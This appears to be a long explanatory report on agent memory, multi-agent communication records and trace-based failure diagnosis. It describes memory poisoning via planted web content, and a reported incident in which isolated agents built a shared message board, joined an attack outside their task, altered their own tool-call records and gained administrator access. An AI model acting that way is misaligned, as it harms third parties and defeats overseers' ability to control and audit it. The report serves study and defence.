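Gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves with experience, so an agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, gains 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in the context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive, at $62.80 per run.

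Despite these gains, memory can start to do harm over longer runs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave a coding agent a long series of ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. The agent could freely revise and delete its memory. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
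|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Memory helped all four models at first. By the end, two did worse than without it, one had lost its entire gain, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points ahead.

Performance can fall even when an agent builds its memory from correct solutions. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 did this with 33 puzzles that it could already solve at least some of the time. Over ten runs, its average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Repeatedly rewriting the memory seems to be the main cause. On a smaller set of 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 kept its perfect score when it wrote the memory from all the solutions at once, but its score fell to about half when it updated the memory after every puzzle.

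In ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, keeping the original runs worked better than distilling them into lessons or workflows. This table compares keeping the runs with three distillation methods.

| Model | No memory | Original runs | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
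| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |

However, agents with memory don't usually do worse than agents without it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared six existing kinds of memory with an agent that had none, on three benchmarks and with three models. Memory lowered the success rate in only 5 of 54 comparisons. In the worst case, Llama 4 Scout's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 29.3% to 7.2% when it used rules extracted from past runs.

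### A true entry becomes false

Suppose that after the session in the repair example, the agent saves a note that the expiry check is on line 42 of `auth/tokens.py`. Two weeks later, a colleague moves the check to `auth/sessions.py` but keeps the old file for an earlier version of the program. The user then reports that the login test is failing again.

The harness loads the note because it closely matches the request. The agent edits line 42 of the old file, and the tool reports that it saved the file. The test still fails because the program no longer runs that line. The agent may suspect its edit and change the line again, even though the mistake is in the note.

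Agents often fail to revise such beliefs. Halfway through the database task in *Continual Learning Bench*, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns. Asawa and colleagues found that frontier models often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after learning that their answers were wrong.

### One case becomes a rule

The agent could also save a general lesson from the repair, such as "if a test fails at a time limit, change `<` to `<=`". That change was right for a token that should remain valid at the exact moment of expiry. In a booking system, one booking may have to end before the next begins, so `<` is correct. If a booking test fails because of a time zone error, an agent that follows the lesson adds a second bug.

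Zhang and colleagues found similar mistakes in stored lessons. In ALFWorld, lessons about putting an object somewhere interfered with tasks that required cleaning the object first. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and removing that workflow raised the success rate.

Deleting a bad lesson may not stop an agent from relearning it. Once the agent has applied the lesson to the booking system, the record of that run contains the wrong edit, and a model that later looks for lessons in the record may infer the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They found associations between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with it but don't prove that one caused the other.

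### An outsider plants an entry

An attacker may be able to influence an agent's memory without access to the memory store. The attacker puts a false statement or an instruction where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a shared document. When the agent saves what it learned, it records the text as a fact or as the user's preference, without its source. The session can end without visible harm.

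Weeks later, a related request causes the harness to load the note along with the user's real preferences, and the agent acts on the note. A filter that examines only the new request finds nothing suspicious. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of persistent memory, that the harmful note is already in the store by then. They also cite research on a slower version with no malicious entries, in which routine interactions gradually weaken an agent's requirement to ask for confirmation.

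Excluding outside content from memory, as Codex allows, reduces this risk but also discards useful information. Labeling each memory as coming from the user or from a web page keeps the information and lets the harness treat the two kinds differently.

### A deleted fact survives elsewhere

Suppose a user mentions a confidential client, the agent saves the name in a note, and the user later asks it to forget the name. The software deletes the note, but a background process has already combined it with other notes into a project summary that includes the name, and the search index may still have an embedding of the original. The next session loads the summary, and the agent mentions the client.

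Ding and colleagues describe this as a common gap in memory systems, which remove the main entry but leave the summaries and embeddings made from it. To delete the fact completely, the software needs a record of which other items the fact contributed to. Few stores keep one, and a plain text search for the client's name would miss a summary that refers to "the bank in Zurich".

### Six questions about a stored item

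The survey treats a stored item as something that can influence or even authorise an action, and gives six questions to ask about it. The table shows these questions applied to the user's ban on changing the test files.

| Property | Question | Answer for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits the item to influence an action? | The user, until the user withdraws it |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and periods does it apply to? | This project, but perhaps only the first repair |
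| Mutability | Can it change, expire or give way to a newer item? | The user can change it, but it shouldn't fade through lack of use |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, when, and who or what has changed it? | A message in the first session, which a model shortened |
| Recoverability | Can anyone undo the item and the decisions based on it? | Only if the software recorded which decisions used it |
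| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | A policy that limits what the agent may edit |

A benchmark that tests whether the agent can repeat the ban would cover none of this, because the agent could still repeat it perfectly a year after the user withdrew it.

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the properties and operations they address, and a work could count under several. They found 160 that address mutability, 153 provenance and 72 authority. Retrieval appears in 269 works, but only 27 include any way to roll back decisions that depended on stored information. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after memory has become corrupted, or what resources it takes.

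These figures describe only the works the researchers selected. Most of their searches targeted topics such as permissions, deletion and rollback, so the selection probably overstates how common such work is in the field. The share of works that address forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

The survey also proposes a test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol. It gives a memory system a series of events, such as a restart, a conflicting fact or a deletion request, then uses fixed rules to check snapshots of what the system has stored. A small pilot examined whether existing memory software exposes the information needed for these checks, and found some fields that it doesn't. The pilot shows what outsiders can verify, but it didn't measure how often agents cause harm. Ding and colleagues list running the protocol on real systems as an open problem.

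### Is most memory disposable?

The survey considers an objection to its own argument. Rollback may be rare because most agents don't need it, since they can overwrite a wrong preference or cached plan. Many agents also serve a single trusted user, so detailed permissions would add overhead without reducing risk much.

Ding and colleagues accept this for information that really is temporary. Their argument applies when an agent keeps information that has consequences, and they give three reasons to think this is common. Deployed systems store credentials, permissions and lists of commitments. Missing controls have caused failures even in simple settings with one user. And some systems designed to learn from experience do worse than an agent without memory.

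The first two reasons are stronger than the third. The decline in the puzzle experiments shows that models write poor lessons, but a record of who authorised each lesson would not have improved them. The objection is also right about many ordinary entries. If a note incorrectly says that a project uses `pytest`, the agent will find out as soon as it runs the command. But if a stored permission to delete files is out of date, the agent may not find out until after it has deleted them.

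### Keeping the original record

Of the ways to repair bad lessons, keeping the runs they came from has the most direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its memory during the puzzle series and measured its accuracy after 400 steps.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
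| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original runs and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Every restriction on rewriting helped, and hiding the earlier lessons stopped their mistakes from influencing new lessons. But the original runs take up more and more space, so an agent that works for years will eventually have to summarise or drop some of them.

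A memory system can also search the raw history alongside its own entries. When He and colleagues added this to SimpleMem, its score on LongMemEval rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the score with two-round search. Two other systems improved by 3 and 5 points. The system can then find details it left out of its entries, but when it has to delete information, it must also delete it from the raw history.

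Wang and colleagues go further and discard every lesson after use. Their method, Anti-Persistence, stores only past runs and their outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves similar runs and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model write temporary advice from them. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments, the agent completed 52.6% of tasks with Anti-Persistence, 34.0% with stored lessons and 27.2% without memory. Misleading runs can still produce the same bad advice more than once, because the runs themselves stay stored.

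### Checking an entry before using it

Keeping the original record doesn't help when the world has changed. In the repair example, the agent could use one tool call to search the repository for the expiry check before editing anything. The survey describes a similar check for stored skills. It records the conditions in the environment that a skill depends on and tests whether they still hold, so that the software can repair the skill if they don't.

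Software can also check a lesson when the agent creates it. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) builds memory from outcomes verified with a world model. The method raised the average score and reduced token use in all four combinations of agent and model in the main test. The methods it was compared with also differ from it in how they store and use memory, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from verification.

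Training may help agents use memory better, but the effect is easy to overestimate. Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the first 20 days of MetaClaw and tested it on the last ten. In Claude Code with Mem0, its score rose from 10.1% to 21.8%. Without any memory, it rose from 9.2% to 16.8%, so much of the improvement with Mem0 probably came from better general performance.

### Dating entries and undoing their effects

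A single date on a note shows how old the note is, but not when its content stopped being true. The survey describes Engram, a memory system that stores both when each fact held in the world and when the system recorded it. Suppose the colleague moved the expiry check on 3 March and the agent noticed on 10 March. Engram would mark the old location as valid until 3 March and link it to the new one. Someone who later investigates an edit from 5 March can see that the agent was still relying on the old location.

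Engram never deletes a fact when a newer one replaces it, which makes such investigations possible. Like FlowState, it therefore needs a separate procedure for deletion requests.

Correcting a memory entry doesn't undo what the agent did because of it. The harness can restore files and running programs from a checkpoint if it saved one at the right moment. The survey reports that the CRAB system increased the share of correct recoveries from 8% to 100% by aligning its checkpoints with the agent's turns. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't remove a bad entry from a memory store outside it, so the agent may repeat the mistake.

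Emails and payments are harder to reverse. Cordon, another system in the survey, holds irreversible actions in an outbox until it has checked which information and permissions they depend on. The check can stop an email if it finds the problem. But if someone discovers a planted entry weeks later, the email has already gone out, and the user needs a list of every action that relied on the entry to know whom to contact.

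## Records of messages between agents and with people

When several agents share a task, each usually has its own context. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues built a test system in which no agent can read another's reasoning or chat history, so an agent can share what it knows only by sending a message or writing a file.

The communication record matters more for a team of agents than for a single agent, because it contains much of the evidence the team acts on. An agent that is told "the tests pass" hasn't seen the test output and has to decide whether to believe the message.

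### Three ways to share a repair

Suppose three agents now work on the repository from the repair example. The user tells agent A to fix the failing login test without changing the test files. Agent B does the repair, and agent C adds a "remember me" option. B changes `<` to `<=` in line 42. C runs into the same fault and works around it in another file by adding one second to every token's expiry time. If the program counts whole seconds, either change alone is correct, but together they keep each token valid for one second too long.

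In one common arrangement, A is a coordinator that gives B and C their instructions and receives only short summaries from them. B reports that it corrected the expiry check, and C reports that the new option works. Neither summary mentions the extra second, so A has no reason to suspect a problem. According to *Linglong Agent Service* (2026), helpers keep large outputs out of the coordinator's context, but the compressed results may leave out important details. Information can also be lost when A gives instructions. If A doesn't pass on the ban on changing test files, C never receives it.

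*AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways for a coordinator to brief helper agents, using 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Helpers did best when the coordinator selected and shortened the relevant history for them. Those given only an instruction lacked details from earlier steps, and those given the coordinator's whole context also received a lot of irrelevant material.

Someone investigating later will find two instructions and two summaries in A's context. The reason for the extra second is in C's transcript, if the harness saved it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing every helper a correlation ID, a shared identifier that lets people match each helper's log to the original request.

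Alternatively, all three agents can read one shared conversation. They then all see the user's ban, and B sees C's message about the extra second if C posts one. But tool outputs and reasoning remain private unless an agent posts them, and every message takes up room in every context. If nine agents each post 20 messages of 200 tokens, the conversation adds 36,000 tokens to each context, or 324,000 across the team. The conversation is easy to inspect because it shows who told whom what, and in which order, but it doesn't show whether an agent did what it announced.

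The agents can also coordinate through shared files alone. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies programmers who each give a task to their own agent, which may not know that the other agents exist. If B and C work in the same folder, C may open `auth/tokens.py` after B's edit and find nothing wrong. If they work on separate branches, which are copies that someone merges later, neither sees the other's change. The edits are in different files, so ordinary merging software reports no conflict. *Context as a Resource* (2026) describes the same kind of failure, where isolated branches pass their own tests but break when merged.

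Version control records exactly which lines changed and when. It includes the reasons only if an agent wrote them in a comment or a commit message, the short note saved with a change. The history also doesn't record who read a file, so an investigator can't tell from it whether C had seen B's correction before adding the second.

### Missing information and unused information

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classified 14.7% of the issues it examined as problems with memory or state. In some, an agent could not retrieve information that the system should have kept. In others, agents worked from different versions of the same information, or one agent's contribution was lost when the software combined parallel results.

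Computer designers have long had formal rules for when one processor's changes to memory become visible to another. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) points out that nobody has defined such rules for agents or built a framework for detecting violations. The problem is also harder for agents, because two notes can contradict each other without sharing any text.

Agents may also receive information and not use it. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of pairs of coding agents, includes cases in which both agents explained their plans and the merged code still failed. *AECP* (2026) lists the three causes that this benchmark identified. In the repair example, they would look like this:

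- C tells B about the extra second, but B doesn't take it into account.
- B promises to update a function that C relies on, but never does.
- Neither agent mentions the expiry check at all.

Broken promises are hard to detect when agents work on separate branches. If agent B reports that line 42 now contains `<=`, agent C can't confirm it by opening the file, because C's copy still has the old line.

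In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had several agents independently write parts of the same class, a unit of code whose functions share data. Their code had to match on details such as whether to store items in a list or a dictionary. The agents did worse than a single agent, and Chacón Sartori estimated that about 11 percentage points of the shortfall came from information that some agents lacked and 16 points from the difficulty of writing compatible code separately.

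Restoring the full specification brought the success rate back to the single agent's 89%. Automatic reports of conflicts between the parts added no measurable benefit, although the detector was 97% precise with the weakest specification. A full specification seems to help with both problems because it also settles choices that the agents would otherwise make separately.

### When each agent leaves the problem to another

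Agents that share a goal may not check whether the team meets it. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. Srinivasan and colleagues used five Claude models to investigate why.

In the main test, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the goals. In each team, a project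 manager divided the program into eight parts, and eight coders wrote one part each. They shared a folder but could not send each other messages.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models.

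Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a shared problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to attempt a fix and often treated the problem as outside their part of the work.

The researchers then tried several changes to the team. A safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could edit any file. A safety document specified the system's safety requirements. The manager wrote it before assigning work and shared it with all the coders. The table gives the increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary team. The last column gives the increase that remains after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent tested the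 complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Increase | Increase after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. The increase from the safety document hardly changes. The document didn't make agents test the whole program more often, so it probably made them more cautious within their own parts. It helped modestly and unevenly across models when used alone. Only the combination of the document and a safety lead reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The group chat's gain was not statistically significant, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

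The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than for the remedy. Another Claude model read the transcripts and judged whether agents had tested the program and noticed harm. It had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so the size of the gap on one task is a poor predictor of the gap on another.

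The study depended on having every agent's transcript. An agent that doesn't test the complete program is unlikely to mention that in a message, so the messages alone would rarely reveal the omission.

### What tool and agent protocols keep

Agents from different developers need common formats for their requests, and these formats affect what anyone can reconstruct later. The Model Context Protocol (2026) covers requests from an agent's software to outside tools. Until July 2026, a tool server could open a session and give it an identifier, which the software sent with every later request. The current version has no sessions, and every request contains everything needed to process it. Under the specification, servers must not infer anything from earlier requests, even on the same connection.

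A tool can still keep information between calls. An online shop, for example, can return a basket number, which the model includes when it adds an item. The number is now visible in the action record instead of hidden in the connection. But because it is ordinary text in the context, compaction can remove it, and the agent may be unable to find a basket that still exists.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) keeps no history of calls. The July version discourages using the protocol's own logging feature and points developers to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It also sets the names of the identifiers that link records from different programs, so one trace can follow a tool call from the agent's application to the server and beyond. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the software must send the call again with a new number, according to the protocol's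 list of changes. A log may therefore contain two requests for one intended action, and a reader may need to look more closely to tell whether the tool acted once or twice.

Human approvals leave a more useful record for later inspection. If a call would delete three files, the server can reply with a question for the user. The agent's software collects the answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached. A log of the repeated call shows both the user's approval and the action it permitted.

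The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers work that one agent delegates to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that each task has an identifier, a status, a message history and results. A separate context identifier groups related tasks. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the delegating agent doesn't see its tools, memory, model or plans. If B belonged to another company, A would have its own request, B's messages and the corrected file. A could not tell whether B had run the tests or opened the test files unless B told it.

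The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the agent that does a task control the task's history. The agent may return fewer messages than the client requests, and it may delete finished tasks. A later "not found" error can mean that the task never existed or that the agent deleted it. A client that may need the record should therefore save its own copy.

In the A2A Protocol, a task can't restart once it has finished. *Life of a Task* explains that a correction becomes a new task in the same context, which keeps each request linked to its own result. The client has to track which result is the latest.

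Like other logs, the task history may differ from what the agent's model read. Pydantic's A2A software, for example, stores the task record separately from the conversation context, whose format can vary by agent.

The history also doesn't always show who gave an instruction. A2A messages have only two roles, "user" and "agent", and the "user" may be an agent acting for someone else. If agent A tells agent B to leave the test files alone, the role doesn't show whether the rule came from the person A is acting for or from A itself. A careful design would include that person's exact words and their source.

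### An unplanned shared memory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

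The board worked as a persistent memory that nobody had designed. When a reset returned an agent to an earlier state, the agent lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. About ten hours after one agent started the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and received a file of the first agent's findings. The new agent later assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents.

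Separate contexts and fresh sessions therefore don't isolate agents that can write to a place others can read. Clearing that place may not isolate them either. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI cleared the original message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents eventually rebuilt it. Anderson also describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories.

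The messages also influenced what agents did. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. METR notes that they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Many had looked for ways to cheat before they found the board, so their behaviour can't all be due to what they read there.

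The same messages later became some of the best evidence. METR's investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could follow an idea from one agent to the next, which isn't possible with a single transcript.

The investigators also checked the two sets of records against each other. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also found that many transcripts had small gaps, partly because of resets.

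A record is stronger evidence if the agents it describes cannot write to it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the record of their own tool calls. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted messages on the board, but could not rule it out because agents had gained administrator access before OpenAI copied the board.

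## Using records to find out why an agent failed

Suppose the agent in the repair example changes a test file at turn 60, although the user told it at turn 1 to leave the test files alone. The model may have disobeyed an instruction it could still see, or the harness may have compacted the history at turn 40 and left the instruction out of the summary. The first failure calls for a stricter permission or a better model, and the second for a harness that keeps the instruction in the model's context. The transcript could look the same in both cases, so the investigator also needs to know what the model read at turn 60, after any masking, compaction and retrieval.

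Saving the complete input of every call would settle this, but it takes a lot of space because each input repeats nearly everything before it. A harness can instead save each event and summary once, along with a list of which ones went into each call. This works only if the harness also records the version of the code that assembled the inputs.

### What a trace should contain

Software engineers call a record of this kind a trace. It consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start, end and result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* standardizes the field names so that different programs can read the same trace. The table lists the fields that matter most when investigating a failure.

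| What the investigator wants to know | Field | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Which session the call belongs to | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Yes, if available |
| Which model the harness requested, and which one answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes, if available |
| Sampling settings | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.seed` | Yes, if available |
| Tokens read, read from the cache, and written | `gen_ai.usage.*` | Yes |
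| Which tool ran, and for which call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Yes |
| General instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| The history the model received, in order | `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
| The model's output | `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| The tool's arguments and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Old records the agent retrieved | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | No |

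With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a trace of the repair would show that the agent ran an editing tool at turn 60, how long that took and how many tokens the model read, but not which file the agent edited or whether the ban was in the input. OpenTelemetry leaves such content out because it is often large and sensitive. For production systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

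The model-name fields are useful because a harness may call a different model from the one the user expects. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Reddit users' complaints that Claude Code passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they realised, and that they could see this only with detailed logging turned on.

The standard is still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved these definitions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there by late August. The list in the old location, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, includes the agent's version and the number of tokens it used for reasoning. It has no field for the reasoning effort the harness requested, or for an instruction to the provider's server to drop part of the history. Developers who rely on that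 list would have to add both fields themselves, and both turned out to matter in spring 2026.

A trace of model and tool calls also leaves out most of the environment. To reconstruct the edit at turn 60, an investigator needs the repository version, the contents of any memory store, and the agent's permissions at that time.

### A bug that removed an agent's reasons

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published a post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

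| Change | In effect | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude reasoned less before acting, unless the user changed the setting |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude lost its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle |
| Length limits in the general instructions | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote less between tool calls and in its final replies |

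The second change was meant to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that the model can later see why it made an edit. The provider's cache drops a session's history after a period of inactivity, and the user then pays to have all of it processed again with the next message. InfoQ reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens and uses up a large part of their allowance with one message. Anthropic decided that when a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness would have the server clear the old reasoning once, to make the first request smaller, and then go back to sending the full reasoning history.

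Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request had the server discard all but the latest block of reasoning. Suppose the user in the repair example goes to lunch after turn 3 and then asks the agent to run the tests. On the next request, the model can still read why it changed `<` to `<=`. One turn later, that reasoning is gone, though the edit is still in the history. If a test then fails, nothing in the context explains why the agent shouldn't change the comparison back. A message sent while Claude was using tools made this worse, because it started a new turn and removed the reasoning behind the work in progress.

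Users found the agent forgetful and repetitive, and it made odd tool choices. Their usage limits also ran out faster than expected, which Anthropic thinks happened because the repeated clearing changed the history and caused cache misses. The symptoms fit the compaction experiments described earlier, in which removing older reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score.

An ordinary transcript would probably not have revealed the cause. The clearing happened on the server, so a copy of the session on the user's computer could still contain an entry for reasoning that the model no longer received. Token counts would have been a better clue, since an affected session should show unusually many cache misses turn after turn.

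The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the context, the programming interface, and the model's extended reasoning. It also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, a condition a quick test would never create.

After the complaints started, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Two unrelated changes made it harder to find: an internal experiment with message queues, and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning. The second happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even engineers who tested the public version didn't see it. The lower default effort also stayed in place until 7 April, so for most of the time the bug was active, users were reporting the effects of two faults at once.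 Anthropic credits users who sent feedback from inside the product or posted examples that others could reproduce.

The post-mortem also describes a small test of automated diagnosis, in which Anthropic gave its code review tool the changes that had introduced the faults. Claude Opus 4.7 found the clearing bug when it could read all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. The test was easier than the original search because the engineers already knew which changes to examine.

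### What users' own logs showed

Before the post-mortem appeared, a customer had tried to measure the decline from outside. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. She attached a report covering 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Claude itself had generated the report, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

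The audit was possible because Claude Code saves every session on the user's computer. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the case, notes that ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor keep session data in the cloud, where users can't analyse it this way. It adds that a public benchmark tracker still showed normal performance when Laurenzo published her figures. Benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes its tasks, while session files also show how it works.

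*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a version of the report with the same totals, gives the details. One measure was the number of files the agent read per edit. The table shows this ratio alongside the dates of changes to Claude Code.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Change during the week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January (data from 30 January) | 21.8 | |
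| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Model starts deciding for itself how long to reason |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered, reasoning text starts to disappear from session files |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Clearing bug introduced |
| 30 March (data to 1 April) | 1.6 | |

The share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% in the first two weeks to 33.7% in mid-March. The user's interruptions of the agent also rose, from 0.9 per 1,000 tool calls to 11.4 in late March.

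The audit had to estimate how much the model reasoned, because the text was missing from more than half of the reasoning blocks. It used the length of each block's signature, a string of encoded data, which had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the text in the 7,146 blocks that still had text. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month. The estimate for the later blocks assumes that this relation held after the text was hidden, which outsiders can't check.

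Cherny replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that hiding the text affected only the display and did not reduce the model's reasoning, and that someone analysing local files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also named two changes that could have reduced reasoning: the new reasoning mode of 9 February and the lower default effort in early March. Text that does appear in the files may also be incomplete evidence because, as the blogger McCanna points out, it is a summary of the reasoning.

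| Claim in the audit | What Anthropic has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code became worse at complex work | Yes, from 4 March |
| The model reasoned less | In part: the lower default reduced reasoning, and Cherny accepted that the February change affected its length |
| The decline began in mid-February | Not covered in the post-mortem, whose first change dates from 4 March |
| The decline followed the hiding of reasoning text | No. Cherny denied a connection, and the audit's own figures fell before the text disappeared |
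| The amount of reasoning depended on server load | No. Anthropic found no fault in the systems that run the model |

InfoQ concludes that the reported symptoms closely match the three causes in the post-mortem, but the dates match less well. The clearing bug was present for only the last week of the audit's data, and the length limits came two weeks after the data ended. The remaining cause is the lower default effort, but according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo replied that her team had already been using the maximum setting and that it hadn't helped. If so, none of the three changes explains most of the decline she measured. The reasoning mode introduced on 9 February is the most likely cause among the known changes, because the same commentary reports that Cherny later accepted that it sometimes assigned no reasoning to a turn.

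In early March, the user also went from running one to three sessions at once to running ten or more, across ten projects. This may have contributed to the later figures, but it can't explain a decline that began in February. The baseline is also small, at about 1,200 edits in the first two weeks compared with about 15,000 in mid-March. Some of the other numbers are unreliable. A hook, a small script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?", was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it in response to the problem, so it may not have been running earlier. The report also lists only 1,498 model requests for all of February, while its other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls by the 12th. Missing logs therefore probably explain a large part of the eightyfold increase in requests reported for March.

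Session files are much better for finding out when an agent's behaviour changed than why. Anthropic's engineers found the third fault by experiment, removing lines from the general instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed that the length limits lowered performance by 3%.

### Asking a model who made the mistake

Long traces take people a long time to read, so researchers have tried using language models to find the mistake. The standard test is the Who&When dataset, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step where a correct action would have made the run succeed.

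The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. The step is much harder to find because a run has only a few agents but may have dozens of steps, and an error often becomes visible long after it was made. Giving the model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time worked better for finding the step.

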